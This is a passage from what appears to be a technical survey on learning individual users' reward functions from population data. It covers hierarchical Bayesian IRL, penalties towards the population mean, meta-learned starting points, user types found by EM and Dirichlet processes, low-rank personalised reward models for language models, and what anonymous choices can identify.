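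The normal approximation is poor for very short records, so it is better to multiply the population prior by the softmax probabilities of the user's actual choices. Without a prior, a single purchase of B made the maximum causal entropy estimate of $w$ infinite. With the population prior, the same purchase moves the most probable value of $w$ only from 1 to 1.13. A single purchase of A instead moves it from 1 to 0.79.

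The assistant must learn $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ from other users, whose true values of $w$ are also unknown. The estimates of $w$ vary more across users than the true values do because each estimate includes sampling error. If the estimates have a variance of 0.45 across users, and each has a sampling variance of 0.20, the true variance is about 0.25. An assistant that did not subtract the sampling variance would use 0.45 and give the new user's record too much weight, moving 31 per cent of the way from $\mu$ to the estimate based on that record instead of 20 per cent.

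With data from thousands of other users, the assistant can measure these quantities precisely. With data from ten, the figure of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.21. If the true value is within one standard error of 0.45, $\tau^2$ is between 0.04 and 0.46, and the new user's estimate is between 1.04 and 1.32.

### A prior over priors

Empirical Bayes handles this uncertainty by picking the best-fitting population prior and treating it as known. Hierarchical Bayes instead keeps a range of possible population priors, weighted by how well each explains everyone's behaviour. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) applied the hierarchical approach to IRL in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. Their method is intended both for one person doing several tasks and for several people doing the same task with different preferences.

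Their main model describes behaviour in three steps:

1. A hyperprior, which is a probability distribution over population priors, produces one population prior.
2. That population prior produces a reward function and a rationality parameter for each person.
3. Each person acts according to the softmax choice model.

Inference works backward from everyone's actions to each person's reward function and the population prior. A new user's choices are therefore evidence about that user and, to a lesser extent, about everyone else.

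In the model, some people can choose more consistently than others. Since choices alone don't show whether a person is more consistent or has larger rewards, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf require each person's rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 across states. This fixes the scale by assumption, so the model cannot be used to infer that one person cares more about everything than another.

The main difficulty is computation. The simplest algorithm randomly guesses a population prior, then a reward function and rationality parameter for each person, and weights the whole set of guesses by the probability of everyone's behaviour under those guesses. Because this probability is a product over people, one bad guess gives the whole set a low weight, even if the other guesses are good. If a random guess had one chance in ten of fitting one person well, a set of guesses for 20 people would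 have one chance in $10^{20}$ of fitting them all well. Each guess also requires solving a planning problem. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf describe samplers that adjust earlier guesses instead of starting again, but Gleave and Habryka judged the inference intractable even for moderately sized problems.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proposed a second model, which replaces the softmax assumption with a prior on how far each person falls short of the best policy. They proved how quickly this model's sampling error shrinks as more policies are sampled, but only for a finite list of candidate reward functions. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards between 0 and 1, and 10,000 sampled policies, the expected error in a state's value is at most about 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 20.

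Their experiments used small simulated problems. In one, each of 20 simulated people provided a single record of 50 steps. The hierarchical model led to better policies than a model that assumed one reward function for everyone. As the researchers added people, the hierarchical model improved while the shared one slowly got worse. This fits the argument for partial pooling, but the researchers drew the reward functions from the kind of distribution that their method assumed, and real users' preferences may not follow such a distribution.

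### A penalty that pulls users towards the mean

Gleave and Habryka looked for a method that needs less computation. They published their code in HumanCompatibleAI's *population-irl* repository (2018), which describes the problem as learning from agents with "different (but correlated) rewards". They assume that the learner already knows which trajectories belong together. Other researchers use the term multi-task IRL for a problem in which the learner must also sort trajectories into clusters. In *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) study this problem with a robot that watches two ways of sorting onions.

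They kept maximum causal entropy IRL and added a penalty on the distance between each user's reward weights $\theta_i$ and the average $\bar\theta$. The printed objective for user $i$ is

$$L_i(\theta_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P\big(\tau_i^{(j)}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta_i-\bar\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\tau_i^{(j)}$ is the user's $j$th trajectory and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since the method maximises the log-likelihood, adding the penalty would push users away from the average. The gradient printed below it has the intended sign:

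$$\nabla L_i(\theta_i)=F(\tau_i)-F(\pi)-\lambda(\theta_i-\bar\theta).$$

Here $F(\tau_i)$ denotes the user's observed feature counts, and $F(\pi)$ denotes the counts that the current weights predict. The last term pulls $\theta_i$ towards $\bar\theta$, so the objective should subtract the penalty.

With that correction, the penalty is the logarithm of a normal population prior with variance $1/\lambda$. A variance of 0.25 in the train example corresponds to $\lambda=4$. The method takes much less computation than hierarchical Bayes because it estimates one set of weights per user and uses the average of the current estimates as $\bar\theta$. However, it does not measure how uncertain the weights are.

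The two formulas also differ in how they combine the user's $N$ trajectories. The objective adds up their log-probabilities, but the paper defines $F(\tau_i)$ as an average over them. With a sum, the user's data eventually outweighs the penalty, whereas an average keeps the penalty's relative strength the same however long the record is. For a traveller with $w=2$ in a population with mean 1, an average and $\lambda=0.1$ would give an estimate of 1.73 even after unlimited purchases of A and B. An assistant should therefore use the sum, or reduce $\lambda$ as the record grows.

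### The gridworld experiment

Gleave and Habryka tested the penalty on a simulated 9-by-9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. They defined three reward functions that differed only in the values they assigned to gold and silver. Silver had positive value and gold was neutral under reward A, gold had positive value and silver was neutral under reward B, and both had positive value under reward A+B. Moves went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time.

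The algorithm received 1,000 trajectories from each of two reward functions and between 0 and 100 from the third, the target. It did not know which squares contained what, so it had to learn a separate reward for every square. The experiment compared all three uses of other people's data:

| Approach | Performance on the target reward |
|---|---|
| Penalty towards the mean | Near-optimal in all 5 runs after 2 trajectories |
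| Target's trajectories only | At least 50 trajectories needed, even in the best run |
| One reward for all trajectories | Good on A+B, but total reward never positive on A or B |

Some runs that used only the target's trajectories still earned negative total rewards after 100 trajectories. The single shared reward did well on A+B because someone who likes both metals is nearly as happy with a policy that collects just one.

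Every method failed when the target was A or B and the algorithm had no target trajectories. If the target is B, for example, the other two rewards both value silver but only one values gold, so their average would probably lead the algorithm to the wrong metal. One or two target trajectories corrected this, so the population was useful as a starting estimate, even though acting on it directly would have been a mistake.

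A personal assistant would probably gain less from other people's data than the algorithm did in this experiment. The algorithm learned from other people's trajectories where the lava was, which is the same for everyone, and only had to learn the choice of metal from the target's. An assistant that already knows each train's price and duration has fewer shared facts to learn. A trajectory that leads to gold is also clear evidence of a preference, whereas travellers with $w=1$ and $w=2$ both usually buy train B. Finally, the experiment had two other "people" with 1,000 trajectories each, while an assistant is more likely to have data from thousands of people with a few dozen choices each.

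The strength of the penalty mattered when data was scarce. Gleave and Habryka tried $\lambda=0.01$, 0.1 and 1. Results varied widely between runs with the weakest penalty, as expected, but also with the strongest, perhaps because it made the result depend too much on which trajectories the other two reward functions happened to produce. After 20 target trajectories, all three strengths led to near-optimal behaviour.

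The main comparison used the best of the three strengths, 0.1, which slightly favours the method. With a real new user, an assistant could not try several strengths and keep the best one. Instead, it could test each strength on many existing users by hiding most of each user's choices and predicting them from the rest, then use the strength that gives the best predictions.

### When good behaviour takes two forms

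The gridworld method needs known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. Gleave and Habryka used adversarial IRL to remove these limits. This method trains two neural networks together. One produces behaviour, and the other learns a reward function that distinguishes this behaviour from the demonstrator's.

Penalising the distance between users' network parameters would not work well here, because a tiny change in one parameter can alter the rewards greatly while a large change in another does almost nothing. They instead looked for a good set of starting parameters $\phi$. The algorithm picks a user, trains for $N$ steps from $\phi$ to reach parameters $\theta_N$, and moves the starting point part of the way there:

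$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\alpha(\theta_N-\phi).$$

It repeats this for many users. The hope is that a new user's reward function will be only a few training steps away.

One test used a simulated car in a valley with a flag on each side. Reaching one flag gave a reward of 100, and reaching the other gave a penalty of 100. When the good flag was always on the same side, the new method and ordinary adversarial IRL both did well, so other people's data added little. When the flags swapped sides at random, good behaviour meant driving left on some occasions and right on others. Ordinary adversarial IRL could not reliably find a good solution in this case, even after 100 trajectories. The version with shared starting parameters also failed, because it can find a useful starting point only if training on each user makes progress.

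The failure therefore came from the underlying IRL method and is not evidence against partial pooling. The failure still matters for personal assistants, because many people behave in more than one way. A traveller may take fast trains to meetings and slow ones on holiday. Gleave and Habryka found another weakness in adversarial IRL. The learned reward often worked only with the policy that the algorithm had trained alongside it, and a new policy trained on the same reward usually failed, which is a problem for an assistant that needs the reward to plan new behaviour.

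### Learning a starting point that adapts quickly

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, independently developed a similar idea for maximum entropy IRL. Their method, MandRIL, splits the demonstrations of each training task into two sets. It looks for starting parameters $\theta$ that, after a training step on the first set, explain the second set well:

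$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big).$$

Researchers call this kind of method meta-learning, because it practises learning from small records.

Taking only a few training steps from a good starting point works much like a population prior, because the estimate stays close to where it started. In the train example with a sampling variance of 1, the user's own loss is $(w-2)^2/2$. One gradient step of size 0.2 from the population mean gives $w=1.2$, the same as the partial pooling estimate. Two steps give 1.36 and ten give 1.89, so taking more steps amounts to using a weaker prior. Xu and colleagues note that the match with a normal prior is exact only in simple cases like this one and is rough for neural networks.

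They tested MandRIL in simulated houses, where a learner had to infer from five demonstrations which place to reach or which object to move. The success rates were:

| Method | Moving an object | Reaching a place | Moving an object, new houses | Reaching a place, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Training from an average reward | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
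| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| MandRIL before any demonstrations | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |

Xu and colleagues report overall success rates in the familiar houses of 77.3 per cent for MandRIL and 65.4 per cent for learning from scratch. The MandRIL figure looks too high. The other methods' totals give the two kinds of task roughly equal weight, and the same weighting would put MandRIL at about 72 per cent. MandRIL does better on either figure, but most of its advantage comes from the harder task of moving objects.

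Training from an average reward did worse than starting from scratch without other people's data. This is called harmful transfer. The average was the right starting point in the train example, but a neural network's starting parameters also affect what it can learn quickly. The average reward may also have mixed conflicting goals that a few demonstrations could not separate.

In a second test, on a simpler navigation task, training from scratch caught up with MandRIL after about 20 demonstrations. MandRIL also relies on the main assumption of partial pooling, that the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones. The tasks differed in their goals, such as which object to fetch. Personal preferences may differ less clearly, and five demonstrations may reveal less about them.

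*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the training steps with a neural network that takes a demonstration and directly estimates a short description $m$ of what the demonstrator wants. A second network computes the reward $f(s,a,m)$ from the situation, the action and that description. Because the second network could learn a reward that doesn't depend on $m$, the training objective also requires that $m$ can be inferred from the behaviour the reward produces.

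Yu and colleagues' method does not need to know which demonstrations share a reward function or what the transition probabilities are. They report that it could infer rewards for new tasks from a single demonstration in several simulated control problems, including a maze and a robot arm. One attempt is enough to show that a robot arm's goal is to push an object to a target, but one train purchase reveals little about $w$, whatever network processes it. For a user with only one recorded purchase, a single value of $m$ would hide most of the uncertainty. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later built on the same approach because the approach can learn from existing demonstrations.

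### From demonstrations to comparisons

Recent methods for personalising language models apply the same idea to users' comparisons of two replies to the same request. The softmax choice model with $\beta=1$ gives the probability that a user prefers each reply. Each comparison is a single choice with no later steps, so the assistant avoids both the heavy planning computations and the ambiguity of potential shaping. But a comparison shows only which reply the user prefers, so an assistant that books a whole journey still has to work out the consequences of each step.

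Cai and colleagues express each user's reward as a weighted sum of base reward functions that all users share. Their method learns these functions together with a starting set of weights. For a new user, it adjusts only the weights, using a few comparisons. Because it learns few numbers for each user, it is less likely to overfit than a method that trains a whole network for each one.

They also address a weakness of learning from the average user. Ordinary meta-learning can make worse predictions for people with unusual preferences in order to do slightly better for the majority, so their training gives more weight to users whom the model predicts badly. They report that the method outperformed the alternatives they tested and served hard-to-predict users better. However, a user can be hard to predict because they answer inconsistently, as people sometimes did in the study of personal memories.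 Giving such users extra weight would make the model fit noise.

Cai and colleagues' method uses its starting weights to produce a single estimate for each user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead infers a probability distribution over a new user's weights from a few comparisons. Its population prior combines several bell curves, so it can represent a population with more than one common set of preferences. The method recovers part of what Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's model offered, but uses a neural network instead of slow sampling. If the distribution is accurate, an assistant can use it to decide whether to act on its estimate or ask the user a question first.

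## Describing users by types or by a few shared dimensions

A normal population prior pulls the estimate for every new user towards one average, which may describe nobody. If half the travellers have $w=0.5$ and the rest have $w=2$, the average of 1.25 is a trade-off that no traveller makes. An assistant can represent such a population better by sorting users into types that each have their own reward function, or by describing each user with a few weights on reward components that everyone shares.

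### Sorting users into types

If the assistant already knew each type's reward function, it could work out which one best explained a user's choices. If it knew who belonged to each type, it could run ordinary IRL on each group. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between these tasks. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, applied it to IRL:

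1. Choose the number of types, and guess a reward function and a population share for each.
2. Compute the probability that each recorded trajectory came from each type.
3. Set each type's share to its average probability across trajectories. Refit its reward function with IRL, counting each trajectory in proportion to its probability of belonging to that type.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Step 2 is Bayes' rule. The probability that trajectory $\tau_i$ came from type $j$ is

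$$z_{ij}=\frac{\rho_j\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\pi_{\theta_j}(a\mid s)}{\sum_k\rho_k\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\pi_{\theta_k}(a\mid s)},$$

where $\rho_j$ is the type's share, $\theta_j$ its reward weights and $\pi_{\theta_j}$ the softmax policy for those weights.

Suppose four travellers each choose between trains C and D ten times, and take the cheap, slow train D on 2, 3, 8 and 9 occasions. The assistant starts by guessing that there are two equally common types, with $w=1.2$ and $w=1.5$. The travellers' probabilities of belonging to the second type are then 0.06, 0.13, 0.93 and 0.97. Refitting moves the types to $w=1.02$ and $w=1.79$. A second round moves them to 0.97 and 1.91, and they barely change after that. The starting guesses have to differ, because if both types started at $w=1.2$, every traveller would fit both equally well and the types would never separate.

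For a new user, the assistant computes the probability of each type and averages the types' reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues show that the best policy for this average reward has the highest expected reward. The assistant did the same calculation in the first train example, but there it had to assume the values $w=1$ and $w=2$ and their even odds, which EM instead estimates from other travellers' data.

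The average also depends on the scale of each type's rewards. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use one rationality parameter for all types, so a type whose members choose more consistently is assigned larger rewards and has more influence on the average, even if its members' preferences are no stronger than anyone else's.

The algorithm assigns a type to each trajectory rather than to each person, because a driver may want to reach the shop safely one day and hurry to a meeting the next. An assistant can instead assign a type to each person by multiplying the probabilities of all their trips under each type. Classifying each trip separately suits a traveller who wants different things on work trips and holidays, but a single trip is weak evidence of its type.

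### Leaving the number of types open

EM needs the number of types in advance. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed this requirement by adding a Dirichlet process to Bayesian IRL. A Dirichlet process is a prior under which a new trajectory can always start a new type. If $n$ trajectories have already arrived and $n_k$ of them belong to type $k$, the next one has these prior probabilities:

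$$P(\text{join type }k)=\frac{n_k}{n+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{start a new type})=\frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}.$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how readily new types appear. The algorithm combines these probabilities with how well each type's reward function explains the trajectory, and samples different groupings.

The number of types still depends partly on the prior. With $\alpha=1$, the expected number under the prior is about 7 for 1,000 trajectories and 14 for a million. The data can move the estimate away from these numbers, but finding 14 types doesn't necessarily mean that a company has 14 kinds of traveller.

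### A robot that infers its partner's type

*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) tested types with real people. An industrial robot held a box while a person refinished its surface, and the robot had to move the box to a position that suited the person. Fifteen people first demonstrated the task by working on the box and telling the robot how to move it. The researchers used a version of EM to group these demonstrations by which action tended to follow which. They found four types, which differed in whether the box moved left or right and whether the robot tilted and lowered it. They then used IRL to fit a reward function to each type.

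With a new partner, the robot kept a probability for each type and updated it as the person's hand moved. It used these probabilities to plan, so it could wait for enough evidence before moving the box.

Thirty-six other people took part in the main experiment, and the analysis covered 30 of them. Each person worked with the robot under three kinds of control: their own spoken commands, reward functions that an expert had written for four types, and the learned reward functions. People agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions under either automatic method than when they gave commands. They also found the robot more responsive with the learned rewards than with the expert's. Average completion times were 102.8 seconds with learned rewards, 111.4 with the expert's and 107.4 with commands, but the differences were not statistically significant. In a later analysis by working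 position, the task took less time with learned rewards than with commands in two of the four positions and more time in one.

The experiment shows that a robot can use types learned from 15 people to help new users. It is weaker evidence about personal preferences, because the researchers told everyone to work from four positions, on the left or right surface of the box. The types may reflect where people stood more than what they liked. The researchers also did not test a robot that used one reward function for everyone, so we cannot tell how much the types helped.

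Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, but with simulated users. One of their reasons for using types is regulation. A company that sells medical exoskeletons in the United States has to validate the software, and it could check five policies much more easily than one for every patient. Thirty simulated users each labelled 50 or 100 short clips of a moving robot as good or bad. The researchers used EM to group the users and learn a reward function for each group. To keep a small group's reward function from overfitting, they let every user slightly influence the other groups.

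Users were better off with three or five types than with one shared policy or with methods that modelled each user individually. This held for the average user and for the worst-off 30 per cent, and largely persisted when the researchers added errors to the labels. Grouping users while learning their rewards also worked better than estimating each user's rewards first and then grouping the estimates, because the individual estimates were unreliable. But these results come from sparse data, where individual methods are weakest. With longer records, treating users of the same type alike becomes a limitation.

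### Users who fall between types

Suppose that $w$ follows the normal distribution from the last section, with mean 1 and variance 0.25. The best two types for this population have $w=0.6$ and $w=1.4$. Even if the assistant always picks the nearer type, the average squared error stays at about 0.09 however long it watches. Five types would reduce this to 0.02. With partial pooling, the error approaches zero as the record grows.

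A user with $w=1.2$ prefers train C to D by 0.4. If they choose between these trains 50 times, they will take D about 20 times. An assistant that considers only the two types, $w=0.6$ and $w=1.4$, and starts by treating them as equally likely will then conclude, at odds of about 600,000 to 1, that the user's $w$ is 1.4. It therefore books D, although the user prefers C. The odds are high only because 1.4 explains the record much better than 0.6 does.

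The assistant could find this mistake by comparing the type's predictions with what the user did. A traveller with $w=1.4$ would take D about 27 times out of 50. The user took it 20 times, about two standard errors fewer, which is a reason to doubt the type but not proof that it is wrong.

A Dirichlet process could give this user a new type, but only after many choices. If 500 earlier travellers belong to the $w=1.4$ type and $\alpha=1$, the prior odds against a new type are 500 to 1. Even if the new type fitted the user's record perfectly, it would take about 140 choices to overcome those odds, and many users' records are shorter than that.

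### Weights on shared reward components

An assistant can represent people who fall between types by letting them mix several components:

$$r_u(s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_{u,k}\,b_k(s,a).$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_K$ are base reward functions, which the assistant learns from all users, and $c_{u,k}$ is user $u$'s weight on the $k$th one. A type is the special case in which a user has a weight of 1 on one base reward function and 0 on the rest.

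Suppose travellers who dislike long journeys usually dislike changing trains as well. One component could subtract 1 for each hour and 0.5 for each change, and another could subtract 1 for each £10. An assistant that has seen a user choose only between direct trains can use these components to predict how that user feels about changing trains. It estimates two weights instead of three. With hundreds of features, the reduction would be much larger.

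*Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton, 2018) uses this structure for a robot that learns one task after another. For example, a robot that has learned to load a dishwasher can reuse what it learned about handling plates when its owner teaches it to set the table. The components are shared between tasks rather than users, but the mathematics is the same.

For each new task, the algorithm first runs maximum entropy IRL on that task's demonstrations alone, which gives reward weights $\hat\theta$. It then looks for a short combination $c$ of the shared components, stored as the columns of a matrix $L$, by minimising

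$$(\hat\theta-Lc)^\top H(\hat\theta-Lc)+\mu\lVert c\rVert_1.$$

The matrix $H$ measures how strongly behaviour depends on each reward weight. If a weight barely affects behaviour, the combination can differ from the separate estimate with little penalty, so the shared components largely determine that weight. The last term favours combinations that use few components. Finally, the algorithm updates $L$, which can also improve the rewards for earlier tasks.

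Mendez and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed maximum entropy IRL run separately on each task, and that its advantage grew as it learned more tasks. But it gives every task equal weight, however many demonstrations the task has, which would suit a population of users less well. An unreliable estimate from one user's three choices would influence the shared components as much as a good estimate from another user's 300.

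### Personalised reward models for language models

Personalised reward models for language-model assistants use the same formula, but they replace the state and action with a request and a reply, and learn from users' comparisons of replies rather than from trajectories.

In 2024, Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning, which influenced later work. A neural network takes a user's past comparisons as input and outputs a probability distribution over a latent vector, a short list of numbers that describes the user. The reward model takes this vector as an extra input. The vector plays the same role as the description $m$ of a demonstrator in Yu and colleagues' version of IRL. When users give little feedback, the reward model can learn to ignore the vector, a failure called posterior collapse.

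Low-rank reward models, such as LoRe and PReF (both 2025), use the weighted sum directly. They learn the base reward functions from many users, then fit a new user's weights to that user's comparisons. "Low-rank" means that a few base functions are enough to reconstruct everyone's rewards. Meta Reward Modeling (Cai and colleagues, January 2026), which learns its starting weights, used only two base functions, and adding more made little difference. People's judgements of replies may differ in only a few ways, or the data may have been too sparse to reveal more.

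*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (April 2026) describes a method that sets a new user's weights without fitting them directly. A network turns each comparison into a bell curve over possible users, and the method multiplies these curves together. It then gives most weight to the base reward functions whose own bell curves are closest to the result.

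A weakness of combining comparisons this way is that contradictory answers do not by themselves make the estimate less certain. If two comparisons each produce a curve with variance 1, the product has variance 0.5, whether the curves agree or point to opposite kinds of user. The network can allow for inconsistency only by assigning a wide curve to each comparison separately.

### How much personalisation improves predictions

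Researchers tested both methods on two datasets of comparisons made by real people. PRISM contains conversations in which people rated replies from several language models. Cai and colleagues used data from 1,287 of its users, with about 6 dialogues each. In Reddit TLDR, people compared two summaries of the same post. Its 40 users each labelled about 3,750 pairs, but the researchers gave the models only 50 pairs from each new user to imitate a short record. The April study also used PersonalLLM, whose users are simulated.

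The table shows how often each method predicted a new user's choice correctly. The shared model in each row is trained on everyone's comparisons and gives all users the same rewards:

| Data | Examples from each new user | Method | Shared model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | About 3 dialogues | Meta Reward Modeling | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| PRISM | About 10 comparisons | Variational Reward Factorization | 60.2% | 61.6% |
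| Reddit TLDR | 50 comparisons | Meta Reward Modeling | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| Reddit TLDR | 50 comparisons | Variational Reward Factorization | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| PersonalLLM | 9 comparisons | Variational Reward Factorization | 90.5% | 95.1% |

The two methods' scores are not directly comparable because the methods use different language models. Cai and colleagues also report slightly higher scores for Meta Reward Modeling, such as 65.2 per cent on PRISM, but they obtained those with a newer underlying model than the shared baseline appears to use.

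For real people, personalisation raised accuracy by between 0.7 and 2.0 percentage points. The smallest gain is one more correct prediction in about 140. Learning from other people helped much more. On PRISM, training an off-the-shelf reward model on everyone's comparisons raised its accuracy for new users from 59.5 to 64.2 per cent.

Other personalised methods often did worse than the shared model. Variational preference learning scored below the shared model for new users on both real datasets, in both studies. Fitting Cai and colleagues' weights to each user separately, without a learned starting value, reduced accuracy on PRISM from 64.9 to 63.1 per cent. On PersonalLLM, PReF was 94.4 per cent accurate for users in its training data but only 81.1 per cent accurate for new ones. These methods may do better when their own developers tune them, but the results fit the earlier warning about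 estimating each user's preferences separately from short records.

The gain on PersonalLLM is larger, but that test favors the method. Each simulated user scores replies with a weighted sum of the same ten reward models, which is exactly the structure Variational Reward Factorization assumes. Real people's preferences may not have that structure.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from knowing the user. On PRISM, Variational Reward Factorization had its largest lead over the next-best personalised method, 1.9 per cent, when each new user supplied only one comparison. A model can learn little about a person from one comparison, so the method may partly have learned a better reward function for everyone. This could be checked by giving the model a different user's comparisons. If accuracy barely fell, the improvement would not come from personalisation. But when Cai and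 colleagues tested the effect of adding examples, accuracy rose for all the methods, which suggests that the models learned something about individual users.

The train example shows how large the gain could be if preferences varied more. With the normal distribution of $w$ used above, an assistant that treats everyone alike predicts choices between C and D correctly 67 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for one given each user's exact $w$. The gains on real comparisons are far smaller than these ten points, either because a few examples reveal little or because people mostly agree about which reply is better. The PRISM comparisons in the April study probably increase agreement, since each one pairs a user's highest-rated reply with their lowest-rated, and many people would reject a very bad reply.

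Predicting preferences better also does not necessarily improve the service users get. Cai and colleagues did not test whether their model improves the replies that users receive. The April study used its reward model to choose among eight replies and reports that the choices improved, but the judge was another language model, which was given a profile of the user.

Much of this carries over to IRL. An assistant can replace the probability of a comparison with the probability of a trajectory and keep the shared components, the learned starting weights and the estimate of uncertainty. The total reward of any fixed plan is still a weighted sum of component totals, so the assistant can compute those totals once and reuse them for every user. But to predict behaviour, it has to solve the soft Bellman equations again whenever it changes a user's weights. The measured gains may also not carry over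 at all. The next section covers whether behaviour can reveal the types or components even in principle.

### Preferences outside the learned components

Shared components can represent people who fall between types, but not people whose preferences don't match any mixture of the components. In the train example, one component combined a dislike of long journeys with a dislike of changes. Suppose a user values time as usual but does not mind changing trains. The assistant can fit this user's choices between direct trains perfectly, so its error can show only when a journey involves a change. If it has to choose between a direct train and one that costs the same, takes 20 minutes less and involves a change, it expects the user to prefer the direct train by 0.17, when they actually prefer the faster one by 0.33.

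Variational Reward Factorization also requires weights that are not negative and add up to 1. If every base reward function favours short replies, no choice of weights can describe a user who likes long ones.

The method can also give its highest confidence to the users it represents worst. In a simple one-dimensional version, suppose two bases sit at 0 and 1, with equal spread and a temperature of 1. A user at 0.5 gets equal weights, and the method reduces its confidence wherever the two bases disagree. A user at 5 is far from both bases but gets a weight of 0.9999 on the nearer one. Disagreement between the bases then barely lowers the method's confidence, so it treats this user as a clear example of one base. Training discourages the network from placing users so far away, but this makes unusual users look more typical instead of identifying them as unusual.

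It is hard to tell from the available data how many such users there are. On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling was right only 37.9 per cent of the time for the tenth of new users it predicted worst, but chance alone could explain so low a figure. If each user had about nine test comparisons, as in the April study, and the model were equally accurate for everyone, the worst tenth would still score about 37 per cent. To find users the model does not fit, researchers would have to check whether the same people remained hard to predict in a second set of comparisons.

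An assistant can reduce the damage by adding a personal correction to the shared components, with a penalty that keeps it near zero until the user's own choices justify a larger correction. It would then learn from a few journeys with changes that this traveller does not mind them. Nikolaidis and colleagues propose a similar combination for types, in which the robot starts with the policy for a new partner's type and refines it as they work together.

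## What data from many people can identify

An assistant could use records of many people to estimate the average of their reward functions, the distribution of reward functions across the population, or the reward function of its user. A company choosing one default setting for everyone needs the average, an assistant using a population prior needs the distribution, and an assistant booking a journey for someone needs that person's reward function. Data that determine one of these can leave the others undetermined, even if the data cover an unlimited number of people.

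### One choice from each person

Suppose a million people each choose once between A and B, and half of them choose A. Everyone may be indifferent and pick A half the time, or half the people may pick A 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. Both populations produce the same totals.

Observing two choices from each person would distinguish the indifferent population from the divided one. People in the indifferent population choose the same option twice 50 per cent of the time. In the divided population, the probability is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. About ten people who each choose twice are enough to separate these rates by two standard errors. Adding a million people who each choose once would not help.

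If a new user picks A, the chance that they pick A again is still 50 per cent in the indifferent population, but 82 per cent in the divided one. An assistant that has only the totals cannot tell whether to learn from the user's choice or ignore it.

Varying the options does not always solve the problem. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider users whose reward is a weighted sum of features. If half the users have weights $\theta$ and the other half have $-\theta$, the softmax choice model predicts an even split on every pair of options, whatever the value of $\theta$. The data therefore cannot show how strongly the two halves disagree.

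One choice from each person can be enough to distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one if there are three options. Suppose three trains range from cheap and slow to expensive and fast in equal steps. In the divided population, half the travellers choose the cheaper of two neighbouring trains 90 per cent of the time, and the rest choose the faster one equally often. Any pair of trains then splits the divided population evenly, just as it would an indifferent one. But when all three are on offer, 10 per cent of the divided population choose the middle train, compared with a third of the indifferent population.

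Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a theorem by Fox and colleagues. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the features vary enough and independently of who is choosing, and that extreme preferences are not too common. The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If everyone disliked compromises, the middle train would be just as unpopular, but an assistant that assumed weighted sums would have ruled out this preference and would wrongly infer a divided population.

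The researchers also ran an experiment with simulated users who had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, and the researchers trained several language models to suit the different personalities. When users chose between two options, the best model for each of the opposite personalities was right 51.5 and 55.0 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing. With three options, it was right 58.4 per cent of the time for both. But accuracy for the remaining personality fell from 65.1 to 63.4 per cent, and models trained on users whose personalities the researchers knew scored between 71 and 77 per cent. The third option helped with the opposite personalities, but one choice per person was still a poor way to find the groups.

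### What disagreement means

An even split may also arise because some people have no preference, or can't compare the options, and pick one only because the form requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish this from lasting differences between people and from preferences that change from one occasion to the next. They prove that anonymous choices between two options determine only the average preference, and they work out exactly which combinations of the three explanations fit any given average.

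Repeated choices reveal the lasting differences. Score each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance across people of their average scores. The paper proves that

$$P(\text{two people disagree})-P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves})=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

In the divided population, two randomly chosen people disagree 50 per cent of the time, and one person's two choices differ 18 per cent of the time. The gap of 32 percentage points gives $\tau=0.64$, the correct value for average scores of 0.8 and −0.8. In the indifferent population, both probabilities are 50 per cent, so $\tau=0$.

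A company cannot tell from repeated choices whether someone's preferences fluctuate or they have no preference, because both produce random answers. To find out, it has to let people decline to choose. Saravanan and colleagues argue that the company should average out the noise if preferences fluctuate, personalise if people differ, and ask more questions or hold back if people have no preference.

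The experiments use only simulated data that fit the theory. The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's preferences. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would look like a lasting preference.

### When the majority's choice is worse on average

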